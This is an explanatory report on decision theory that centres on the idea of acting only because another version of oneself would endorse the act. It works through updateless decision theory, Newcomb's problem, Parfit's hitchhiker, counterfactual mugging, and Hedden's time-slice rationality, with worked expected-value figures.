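# Acting because a version of yourself elsewhere would endorse it

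## The idea and the decision problems behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts when it cannot be sure how each will turn out. Under the standard theories, the agent picks the act that looks best given its present situation and everything it has learned so far. Some decision theorists think it can be right for an agent to do something it has no present reason to do, only because another version of itself would endorse the act. The other version might be the agent as it was last week, a copy of it in another place, or the agent as it would have been if a coin had landed the other way.

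The idea appears in this general form in a footnote to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The essay describes sometimes doing something "only because it would be endorsed by a version of myself" elsewhere in spacetime, in a universe that may be actual or hypothetical, and calls such decision making "UDT-like". UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should pick the plan that is best according to its prior beliefs and then do whatever that plan prescribes for what it observes.

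In the essay's main text, a person's plan of action counts as "UDT-like" in a given decision problem if it picks the same acts as some updateless agent would, whether or not the person is updateless. This definition works for readers who know what an updateless agent is. The footnote is an attempt to convey roughly the same idea without mentioning UDT or updatelessness. No reason is given for this, but one is easy to guess from the rest of the essay, which is about what non-tautological grounds could move someone who was not born a UDT agent to behave like one. A description that only makes sense within the theory would be a poor place to begin such an argument. Describing the behavior instead probably has a practical advantage too, because UDT has several variants and the description leaves open which of them, if any, a person has in mind.

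The footnote describes a way of deciding without recommending it. As advice, it becomes the rule that you should, at least sometimes, do an act solely because another version of you would endorse it. This report calls that rule the endorsement criterion and defines its terms, which the footnote leaves undefined. A *version* of an agent is the same agent, or one that reasons in the same way, at another time, in another place or in a possible world that may not be actual. A version *endorses* an act if, given its own information and preferences, it would prefer that the agent do the act.

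The words "only because" carry most of the weight. Someone who booked a dental appointment in March and turns up for it in April is doing what her March self would endorse, but she also has teeth in April, and they are reason enough. The criterion concerns acts with nothing else in their favour: leave out the other version's preference, and the agent would do something different. This makes it a strange rule, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* is frank about the cost. Doing the updateless thing where it differs from the ordinary thing means, at least to a first approximation, doing something that is bad by one's current lights. (The word "sometimes", on the other hand, sets a low bar. A person who acts this way once, in one odd problem, already qualifies.)

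### Terms from decision theory

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in terms of benefit to oneself. An act has nine chances in ten of bringing some benefit B, and one chance in ten of bringing a loss twice as large. Its expected benefit is 9/10 × B − 1/10 × 2B, or seven-tenths of B. If B is $100, the expected benefit is $70. Writers on the problems that follow mostly use dollars to represent utility, as though the agent cared only about money and valued every dollar equally.

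*Updating* means revising one's probabilities to reflect what one has observed, and then comparing one's options. Suppose a die lies under a cup. The chance that it shows a six is 1/6. If an honest onlooker peeks and reports an even number, the chance rises to 1/3. Anyone about to bet on the die would ordinarily use the new figure.

A judgement is *ex ante* if it comes before the relevant information arrives and *ex post* if it comes after. Buying fire insurance can be sensible ex ante even if, after a year without a fire, it turns out ex post to have been a waste of money. Updatelessness, as the essay roughly defines it, is the maxim of choosing the act you would have wanted to commit to ex ante, before you learned everything you know now. This definition leaves open what counts as the ex ante standpoint, and much depends on the answer.

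A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and leave it at home otherwise" is a policy. Only one of those forecasts will arrive on a given morning, so part of any policy consists of instructions for situations that don't occur. In everyday life, those instructions don't affect the outcome, since what a person would have done in the sunshine makes no difference to how wet she gets in the rain. But in some of the problems below, the outcome does depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never occurs.

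*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would cause the best expected outcome. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that is evidence of the best expected outcome. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes EDT as choosing the action you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. The two rules usually agree. For example, working harder at the office helps to cause a promotion and is also good news about one's chances of getting it.

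They differ on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday Omega, an imaginary superintelligence whose predictions are almost always right, predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

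A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the box. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the million is there, then by Carlsmith's arithmetic taking one box is worth $10,000 in expectation and taking both $11,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more at any other probability too, so the agent takes both. An EDT agent lets the probability depend on its choice, because taking one box is strong evidence that Omega foresaw that choice. Taking one box is then worth about $1,000,000 and taking both about $1,000, so the agent takes one.

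Neither theory is updateless as philosophers usually state it. Followers of both first update their beliefs on what they have observed, then compare the available acts.

### An earlier time: Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger, the only other driver for miles, stops. He cannot pay her on the spot, but he promises her a great reward if she drives him home. In this story he is transparent, so a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him than keeping it. He knows this, so he knows he would break the promise, and the driver can see that he knows. She leaves, and he spends the night in the desert.

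Parfit thinks the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home. If he knows that he will never do what is worse for him, he knows that he will not pay when the time comes, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, however much he wants to make that decision.

Parfit's own interest was in whether a theory of rational self-interest can defeat itself, and he put no figures on the case. Decision theorists who took it up later raised the stakes. In a common retelling the driver is an expert reader of faces, the price is $100 from a cash machine in town, and a traveller who stays behind dies. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. The outcomes are then:

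- he gets the ride and pays: $999,900
- he gets the ride and does not pay: $1,000,000
- he gets no ride: $0

In the desert, a traveller whose intentions show on his face cannot get the ride if he means to keep his money. He can hope for $999,900 if he is someone who will pay, and nothing if he is not. In town, after the ride, he is choosing between $999,900 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't.

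The version that endorses payment is the traveller's earlier self, back in the desert. Once in town, a traveller who considers only his present situation keeps the $100. If he follows CDT, he refuses to pay because nothing he does at the cash machine can put him back beside his broken-down car. If he follows EDT, he also refuses, because he can already see that he is in town, so refusing is no longer evidence that he was left behind. The driver can predict this, so she leaves a traveller who follows either theory to die in the desert.

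Many people would pay out of gratitude or because they dislike breaking promises. The case raises no puzzle for them, because they have a present reason to pay. The hitchhiker case is an instance of the endorsement criterion only if the traveller has no such feelings and pays anyway.

### A branch that did not happen: counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker problem, the version that endorses the act once existed, and the agent remembers being it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the version that benefits never exists.

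Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up heads (tails in Nesov's version), so Omega asks you for $100 and will give you nothing in return. It adds that if the coin had come up tails, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on heads. Omega is perfectly honest and can work out what you would have done even in cases that never arise.

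Before the toss, each side of the coin has a probability of one half. A policy of paying on heads has an expected value of

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss you know that it was heads. Paying now costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and the $10,000 belongs to a course of events that did not take place.

Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The deal is unique and you will never meet Omega again, so paying would not help your reputation. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit yourself beforehand, say by signing a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega its $100. A postscript addresses the possibility that the other outcome might be real somewhere. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a chance event with two possible results can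 have both, each in its own branch of the universe. Nesov therefore asks you to suppose that this coin gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that you do not care about the rest.

An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay. Under CDT, it refuses because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. Under EDT, it also refuses, because it already knows from the coin flip that it won't receive any money, so paying can't be evidence that it will.

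Two versions of you would endorse paying. One is the self before the toss, which stood to gain $4,950 on average. Even this self is partly hypothetical, because the real one had never heard of the game and would have endorsed paying only if it had known the terms. The other is the self in the tails branch. In an example from a reader's comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega walks up to you a moment from now and apologises that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you said no. You would then certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays.

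These two versions agree on Nesov's figures but could disagree on others. The self in the tails branch bears none of the cost, so it would favour payment for any reward. If the reward were only $50, it would still want you to pay, but the self before the toss would not, because it would face an expected loss of $25.

Other readers looked for everyday versions of the problem. One proposed a sweepstake with $100 tickets and a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets are left, one of them the winner, and the seller calls while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel that they owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Replies under the post show how this case differs from the original. Bob is a friend you will deal with again, and you might want him to do the same another time. It is also unclear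 whether he would have withheld the winnings from a neighbour unwilling to cover the loss, whereas Omega pays the $10,000 only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after losing.

At least one similar bargain predates Nesov's. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* points to a case that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran relayed in 2007. In it, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day and must decide how to treat the beggar.

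### Another place: a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting the other. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Philosophers have long asked what happens if the players are very similar. Carlsmith, who cites David Lewis and Douglas Hofstadter as earlier writers on the question, considers players who are exactly alike.

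You are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself and does not care about its copies. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, puts the two of you far apart, and gives you both exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either cooperate by sending the other $1,000,000 or defect by taking $1,000 for yourself. Even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not pass between you in time to matter.

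| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, your copy gets $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000, your copy gets $0 | $1,000 each |

The exact sums do not matter much. The structure would be the same if each player received 5 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and a lone defector received 10 while the other player received 1.

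Your copy is the version of you that endorses your cooperating. Its reasons are as selfish as yours, since it receives the million only if you send it. The copy would do even better if it defected while you cooperated, but identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so barring a malfunction, you either both cooperate or both defect.

This time, what an agent does when it considers its own present situation depends on which standard theory it follows. A CDT agent defects, because its choice has no influence on the copy and defecting brings it an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. If it starts out 99% sure that the copy will defect, it values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000, just as it valued the boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's, so it expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting,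 and it cooperates.

The EDT agent does not need the copy's endorsement, because it already has a present reason to cooperate: it expects to end up richer if it does. Its cooperation therefore falls outside the criterion, as the dental appointment did. Carlsmith regards his own case for cooperating as direct in this way. He says that he could make it equally well before or after the copying, and that it does not rest on having wished to commit oneself in advance. To cooperate *only because* the copy would endorse it, an agent would have to give no weight to its choice as evidence about the copy.

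The problem arises even when the copy is imperfect. Carlsmith also considers small copying errors, some randomness in the surroundings, and programs with different-colored hats, one blue and one red. Such differences may well make the programs diverge in trivial matters, such as what each scribbles on a whiteboard, while leaving their choices to cooperate or defect strongly correlated. The difference in inputs is more serious if one program learns that the other has already chosen. Some people who see a light signaling that the other has chosen begin to reason that they can't affect that choice and might as well defect, which they would not have done without the signal.

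## How choosing by another version's endorsement differs from ordinary choice

An ordinary agent and an updateless one both pick the option with the highest expected utility, but they differ in what they count as an option and in which probabilities they use.

### The rules side by side

Let *a* stand for an act, *o* for what the agent has observed, and E[U | ...] for expected utility given whatever follows the bar. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two standard rules essentially like this:

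- EDT: choose the act with the highest E[U | a, o]
- CDT: choose the act with the highest E[U | do(a), o]

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that the agent calculates as though something outside it had set its act. An act set from outside gives no evidence about the agent's character, so it gives none about what a predictor foresaw or what a copy will do. An EDT agent treats its act as evidence about all of these.

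Both rules condition on *o*. In counterfactual mugging, *o* is "the coin came up heads", so followers of both rules refuse to pay.

Wei Dai set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) as a design for a computer program. The program has access to its own source code, receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the first version, UDT 1.0:

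EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

X is the input, Y is a possible output, and E is a complete history of the worlds that the program's preferences cover. M is the probability that E would occur if the program answered X with Y. The sum runs over all histories, and the program returns the Y with the highest total. Dai calls M the program's "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT 1.0 differs from EDT in that it "simply drops the observations". McAllister's formula still includes the input, but only to identify which question the program is answering. Histories in which the program receives a different input keep their full weight.

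Dai works through counterfactual mugging with a program that starts with $100. If it pays on heads, it has nothing on heads and, provided Omega predicts correctly, $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before. Omega can be imperfect, since Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes it more likely, by a large enough margin, that Omega predicted payment. With these sums, anything over one percentage point is enough.

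An agent that doesn't update on its observations can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw the program must give the probability that the ball will be red. The more probability it gives to the actual colour, the better it scores. The best plan is to give the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. An agent that updated would give the same numbers, but the updateless program gives them because this plan has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

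UDT 1.0 evaluates one output at a time, which can lead it to choose badly. In an example from the wiki entry, somebody tosses a coin, shows you the result and asks whether you want $10 or $20. They also simulate what you would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and you get nothing unless the two answers match. The sensible plan is to say $20 whatever the coin shows. Suppose, however, that a UDT 1.0 agent starts out 90% sure that its counterpart will say $10, regardless of what it says itself. The expected value of saying $10 is then 0.9 × $10 = $9, and that of saying $20 is 0.1 × $20 = $2, so the agent says $10.

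UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, evaluates whole policies. Before looking at its input, the program finds the policy *f* with the highest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

A UDT 1.1 agent then looks at the input X and returns *f*(X). The coin example has four policies. Always saying $10 is worth $10, always saying $20 is worth $20, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent says $20. In counterfactual mugging, the two versions of UDT agree because Omega asks for a decision on only one side of the coin.

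Choosing a policy is not enough to make an agent updateless. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that wants to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act must also stop conditioning on its observations. If you compare the policies "pay on heads" and "refuse on heads" while still conditioning on the toss having landed heads, the first is worth −$100 and the second $0, just as if you had compared acts. They add that it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that has updated would do something different by choosing among policies.

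A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes illustrates updatelessness. One box holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the other if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and causal and evidential decision theory both recommend doing so. But agents who would do that rarely see the million, and they average $11,000. Agents who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million average $990,010.

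The endorsement criterion fits the same notation. If *v* is another version of the agent, *v* endorses act *a* over act *b* when

Eᵥ[Uᵥ | a] > Eᵥ[Uᵥ | b]

The subscripts mean that both the probabilities and the utilities are those of *v*. In counterfactual mugging, the values are:

| Who evaluates | Chance of tails | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You after heads, by CDT or EDT | 0 | −$100 | $0 |
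| A UDT 1.0 or UDT 1.1 agent | 1/2 | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Your self before the toss | 1/2 | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Your self in the tails branch | 1 | +$10,000 | $0 |

The UDT agent's figures match those of the self before the toss because both give tails an even chance. But a UDT agent always uses its prior beliefs, whereas the criterion doesn't specify which version to consult or what to do if two versions disagree. It also doesn't specify whether *v* should evaluate the act by its causal effects or by what it is evidence of.

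A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes a similar criterion, that a program should do what its creator would want it to do. With enough time and computing power, the creator could write a giant table listing the best output for every input. The program returns whatever that table would have listed for the input it received. One reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. Choosing by another version's endorsement is narrower, because the endorser has to be a version of the agent and a creator usually isn't one.

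The rules also differ in disputes that don't involve a superintelligence. In the wiki entry's example, Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. He steals something small anyway. Carrying out the threat now would only cost her more, so under CDT she should let it go. Suppose the theft costs her the equivalent of $50 and revenge another $500, and that Bob steals 90% of the time from people who let thefts go but 5% of the time from people who don't. A policy of letting thefts go costs her $45 on average, while a policy of revenge costs $27.50, so the version of her before the theft would endorse the revenge.

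### Ten people who want the same thing

In a puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, versions of you disagree even though they have the same interests. Different interests could explain the disagreement in counterfactual mugging, where you lose money on heads and would gain it on tails. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, another LessWrong post, restates Psy-Kosh's puzzle in simpler terms.

Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of the ten, picked at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. Each person learns whether he or she is a decider but learns nothing about the others. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation to charity:

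- $1,000 if the coin came up tails and all nine deciders say yea
- $100 if the coin came up heads and the sole decider says yea
- $700 if every decider says nay, whichever way the coin landed
- nothing if the deciders disagree

Before the toss, the group can work out which answer to agree on. If everyone promises to say yea, the expected donation is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550. If everyone promises to say nay, it is $700, so they should agree on nay.

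In your room, you then learn that you are a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 9/10. Yea now appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which beats $700. Every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all choose yea because of it, the charity gets $550 on average, although each of them expected $910.

Most of the readers who replied accepted the 90% and looked for the mistake in the $910. One way to find it is to imagine the game played twice, once with each result, with everyone saying yea. Nine of the ten deciders see a donation of $1,000 and one sees a donation of $100, so the average decider sees $910. But the nine all see the same $1,000, so the charity receives $1,100 over two games, or $550 a game. A reader suggested dividing each donation among the people who decided on it. Yea is then worth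 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 for each decider, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Nay is still better, as in the original plan, even though the decider has updated.

Several readers noticed that the $910 also rests on an assumption about the other deciders. On tails, the charity gets $1,000 only if all nine say yea. If you expect the others to keep their promise to say nay, your yea earns nothing on tails, because the deciders disagree, and $100 on heads. It is therefore worth $10, against $700 for nay. If you expect the others to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay $70. A CDT agent who trusts the others therefore has a strong present reason to say nay. An EDT agent who is sure that the others will answer as it does compares $910 with $700 and says yea. That agent could keep to nay only because its self before the toss would endorse it.

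Updating helps in one reader's variant of this problem, where the deciders hold rocks and you are an outsider who opens one door and then answers for everybody. If you find a rock, yea really is worth $910. If you don't, yea is worth $190, so it is better to say nay and collect $700. Each happens half the time, so this plan averages $805, which is better than always saying nay, and the outsider would endorse it before opening the door. Unlike the outsider, who may find no rock, the person asked in the original game has always just learned that he is a decider, however the coin lands, because the organiser asks only deciders.

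The deciders in this puzzle can be ten ordinary people, with no copying or memory loss. Some writers nevertheless attribute such puzzles to peculiarities of *anthropic* reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist or occupy a particular position. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) uses the puzzle as an example of a more general problem that people occasionally blame on anthropics.

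### What the wording commits you to

Several words in the footnote that introduced the idea make its description narrower or wider than UDT.

The footnote uses the word "sometimes", so a single act is enough to meet its criterion, whereas UDT 1.1 specifies the agent's output for every input it could receive. A traveller who pays the driver in town and then refuses to pay Omega for the rest of his life meets the criterion, and so does someone who pays Omega and cheats the driver. The criterion also doesn't specify which occasions call for deference, so it can't guide anyone without a further rule that does.

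The words "only because" in the footnote's definition concern motive, whereas the definition Julian Stastny uses in the main text of *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* concerns only behaviour. It requires picking the same acts as some updateless agent. A hitchhiker who pays out of gratitude meets this behavioural definition but not the footnote's. It is harder to find someone who meets only the footnote's. Suppose Omega's reward is $50 and you pay the $100 purely for the sake of your self in the tails branch. An updateless agent that gives heads and tails equal probability would refuse, but one whose prior gave tails more than a two-thirds chance would pay. Your payment can therefore still meet the behavioural definition, since matching any one updateless agent is enough.

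An agent that had been updateless from the start might not fit the footnote either. In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the forum user cousin_it explains Dai's idea as permission to act as if there were no fact of the matter about whether today is Monday or Tuesday, until you learn which it is. An agent who thinks this way chooses for all its positions at once and pays Omega on the basis of its ordinary calculation, without setting its own reasons aside for a version elsewhere. The footnote better describes someone who started out with another theory and is still inclined to follow it.

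Whether an act is done "only because" of an endorsement therefore depends on the theory the agent starts with:

| Act | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | has a present reason | needs the endorsement |
| Cooperating with an exact copy | has a present reason | needs the endorsement |
| Taking one box after seeing the million | needs the endorsement | needs the endorsement |
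| Paying the driver in town | needs the endorsement | needs the endorsement |
| Paying Omega after heads | needs the endorsement | needs the endorsement |

The table applies to agents who care only about their own money in the world they observe and are sure which world that is. Someone who cares about the tails branch for its own sake, or suspects that she is Omega's simulation, may have a present reason to pay.

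Cooperation with a copy also shows that the criterion covers more than updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues consider an updateless form of CDT, which chooses the policy with the best causal effects and ignores observations. It still defects. Neither player in the dilemma observes anything before choosing, so there is no observation to ignore, and the copy's policy is not an effect of the agent's own. The copy would nevertheless endorse cooperation. A CDT agent could act on that endorsement, but making its theory updateless would not lead it to. (An agent that committed itself before the copying would be in a different position, since its commitment would cause what both copies do.)

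The endorsement is hypothetical, so no other version has to actually give it. The agent imagines another version considering the question and must decide how much that version knows. In Omega's game, the agent's self before the coin toss would endorse paying if it knew only the rules. If it also knew that the coin would come up heads, it would not, because it would then have the same information as the agent. The criterion gives a different answer from ordinary choice only if the imagined version lacks certain information the agent has, such as the result of the toss.

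An updateless agent looks back to an ex ante standpoint, but the footnote allows the other version to be at *a different location in spacetime, of an actual or hypothetical universe*, so a future version qualifies. A woman of twenty who cares nothing about her old age, and pays into a pension only because her self at seventy would endorse it, fits the description, though she has used neither a prior nor a policy. It is unclear what counts as "hypothetical". A universe where the coin came up tails surely does, but one where the trillionth digit of π is odd might not be possible at all, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about impossible worlds.

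### Self-recommendation and ratifiability

The philosophers Brian Skyrms, Christopher Meacham and Richard Pettigrew have discussed whether a decision theory recommends itself. One forum thread calls this property "self-endorsement", which makes it easy to confuse with choosing by another version's endorsement. To test for it, someone who follows a theory uses that theory to choose which one to follow from now on. If she would rather switch, her theory does not recommend itself.

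CDT and EDT both fail this test before the game with two transparent boxes. MacDermott and colleagues note that a follower of either theory would accept a chance to bind herself to taking only one box if she sees that it is full, since that would raise her expected winnings. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* lists a forum post from June 2025 whose title uses "endorse" in this sense, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*. Under FDT, or functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of every instance of its decision procedure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats a similar property called tiling as a possible condition of rationality. Roughly, an agent tiles if it would be content to hand over control to successors built on the same principles.

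To test whether a decision theory recommends itself, a person judges the whole theory by her own present beliefs, while someone using the endorsement criterion judges a single act by another version's beliefs. In a world without predictors or copies, causal decision theory (CDT) might recommend itself, but its followers would still never do anything only because another version endorsed it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an act *ratifiable* if, supposing you have firmly decided on it, no alternative looks better. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem fails this test. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, deciding to take only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million. Taking it alone then has an expected value of $990,000, but taking both boxes has an expected value of $991,000, so you would want to change your mind. Taking both boxes passes the test, because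 once you have decided to do so, the expected value is $11,000 for both boxes and $10,000 for one.

Checking whether a choice is ratifiable can also sound like asking another version of yourself for approval, namely the self who has just made the choice. But that self knows everything you know now, plus what you decided. The self before Omega's coin toss knows less than you do, and it endorses paying because it doesn't yet know how the coin will land. The two tests therefore give different answers in counterfactual mugging. Paying is not ratifiable, because refusing still looks $100 better even once you have decided to pay.

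Ratifiability does not settle the question for the ten people in their rooms. Suppose each decider takes his own decision as a sign of what the others have decided. If he has decided on yea, sticking to it is worth $910 and switching to nay is worth $70. If he has decided on nay, sticking to it is worth $700 and switching to yea is worth $10. Both answers are therefore ratifiable, but his self before the toss would endorse only nay.

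## The view that only reasons you have now should count

A defender of the standard theories would tell the traveller who has reached town to keep his $100, provided he feels no gratitude, has no scruples about promises and will never see the driver again. She can grant that in the desert he badly wanted his later self to pay. But she thinks that wish, much like the driver's wish for the money, gives him a reason to act only if he cares about it or it is evidence of something he doesn't know.

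On this view, anything a person cares about now counts, including her old age, her copies and her old resolutions, so the view doesn't require people to be selfish or to live for the moment. A man who would despise himself for abandoning a plan has a present reason to carry it out. The objection to the endorsement criterion is that it has people act on reasons that aren't theirs when they have no present reasons of this kind.

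People often defer to their earlier selves because those selves knew more. Someone who finds a note in her own handwriting telling her not to lend money to a certain cousin should probably follow it, even if she can't recall why she wrote it. In counterfactual mugging, the earlier self knows less, and she endorses paying only as long as she doesn't know the result of the toss. Paying because she endorses it means taking advice from someone who lacks relevant information that you have. An updateless agent would answer that he is evaluating a policy of paying, which has an expected value of $4,950 however the coin landed. The orthodox reply is that he is no longer choosing a policy, only deciding whether to give up $100.

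### A past self with no special authority

Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* turns this attitude into a general theory. A time-slice is a person at a single moment, and Hedden holds that the requirements of rationality apply to each time-slice separately. One half of the theory, *Synchronicity*, is that what you ought to think at a given time does not depend directly on what you thought at other times. The other half, *Impartiality*, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. An earlier self therefore has as much authority over you as a stranger with the same information.

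An example from Hedden makes this view hard to believe at first. Fickle Frank, a physicist, accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, the Copenhagen interpretation by mid-morning, and two other theories by the end of the afternoon, all without new evidence. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt disagree with one another just as widely. Only Frank looks irrational, which suggests that people should be consistent with their other selves in a way they needn't be with their colleagues. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists presumably have different evidence, whereas Frank's stays the same all day. Hedden thinks that a body of evidence supports only one state of opinion, so physicists who disagreed despite having all the same evidence would be as much at fault as Frank.

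Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman in New York enters a teletransporter that vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she has become the first, the second, both or neither. Suppose the woman in Los Angeles learns something new. Hedden argues that to work out what she should believe, we need to know what evidence she has, but not who she used to be. A rule that bound people to their past opinions would force us to settle the question of identity first.

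This doesn't directly challenge the endorsement criterion, since both duplicates reason as the woman did and so count as versions of her whether or not either of them *is* her. But Hedden also argues against people who replace identity with psychological continuity. Continuity comes in degrees, so they have to explain how much deference each degree calls for. They also have to explain why being continuous with somebody should make her opinions binding. A defender of the criterion similarly has to explain why an agent's reasoning as you do should give its wishes a claim on you.

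*Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with belief, but Hedden had already treated action similarly in his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). He argued that your options at any moment are just the decisions you can make at that moment. You can decide tonight to train for a marathon, but you can't do six months of training tonight, because that depends on what your later selves do. If he is right, only decisions can be rational or irrational, and UDT 1.1 is mistaken from the start, because it ranks policies that no time-slice can carry out. Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, supports time-slice theories by analogy with ethics. She suggests that we should understand someone torn between two interpretations of her situation as we understand someone torn between values that have no common measure.

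Critics reply that much of what rational people do takes time. A review of Hedden's later book, *Reasons without Persons*, gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which nobody can finish without choosing a subject and sticking to it. Hedden can accept the example, since a student who still wants the degree in her third year has a present reason to attend her lectures, and her earlier choices have made one subject much quicker to finish than the others. Podgorski (2016) rejects the theory's basic premise. He takes rationality to be a matter of norms that apply over time, and sketches a view in which they govern mental processes. Hedden's theory also depends on finding rules for single moments that reproduce the steadiness of a sensible person's opinions. Philosophers are still looking for such rules, and Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, examines the most promising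 attempts.

### Whether a sure loss proves anything

The usual argument for consistency over time is that people without it lose money. Hedden's example works for any two propositions, such as that it will rain and that the favourite will win a horse race. You think there is a 50% chance of rain and a 75% chance that the favourite will win if it rains. But you are disposed to have only 65% confidence in the favourite once it has rained. A bookmaker who knows this offers you two bets today. With the first, you win $25 if it rains and the favourite wins, and lose $75 if it rains and the favourite loses. With the second, you win $5 if it rains and lose $5 if it doesn't. If it rains, he will offer you a third bet, on which you lose $35 if the favourite wins and win $65 if it loses. Each bet is exactly fair by your beliefs at the time, so you will accept if he adds a cent to each day's offer.

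| What happens | Bets taken today | Bet taken after rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, favourite wins | +$30 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Rain, favourite loses | −$70 | +$65 | −$5 |
| No rain | −$5 | none | −$5 |

You lose a cent or two less than $5 in every case. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*, or a *diachronic Dutch book* if you accept the bets at different times.

Hedden treats this case as a prisoner's dilemma between two time-slices of the same person. Suppose it rains. Today's self prefers to take her bets whatever tomorrow's self does, and tomorrow's self prefers to take hers whatever today's self did, yet both would rather that neither had bet. Hedden thinks two prisoners who both confess need not be irrational, even though both would have been better off keeping quiet. Saying that the two selves must be irrational assumes that a person's time-slices owe each other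 more than two people do, which is the claim in dispute.

The same structure can arise when a person's values change. Hedden borrows Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist in middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to the left, and at sixty he will be able to give the other $50,000 to the right. Each self prefers to donate, whether or not the other does. If both donate, the gifts cancel out and the money is gone, which both consider worse than keeping it. If each refrained only because the other would endorse it, the nobleman would keep his $100,000. But if only the young man refrains, he gets the result he likes least, an unopposed gift to the right.

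On Hedden's account of options, the nobleman cannot be faulted for his sequence of acts, because the sequence was never an option for either self. This answers the objection that he must be irrational whatever he does, since he either performs a sequence of acts he ought not to perform or at some point withholds a donation he ought to make, given his preferences at the time.

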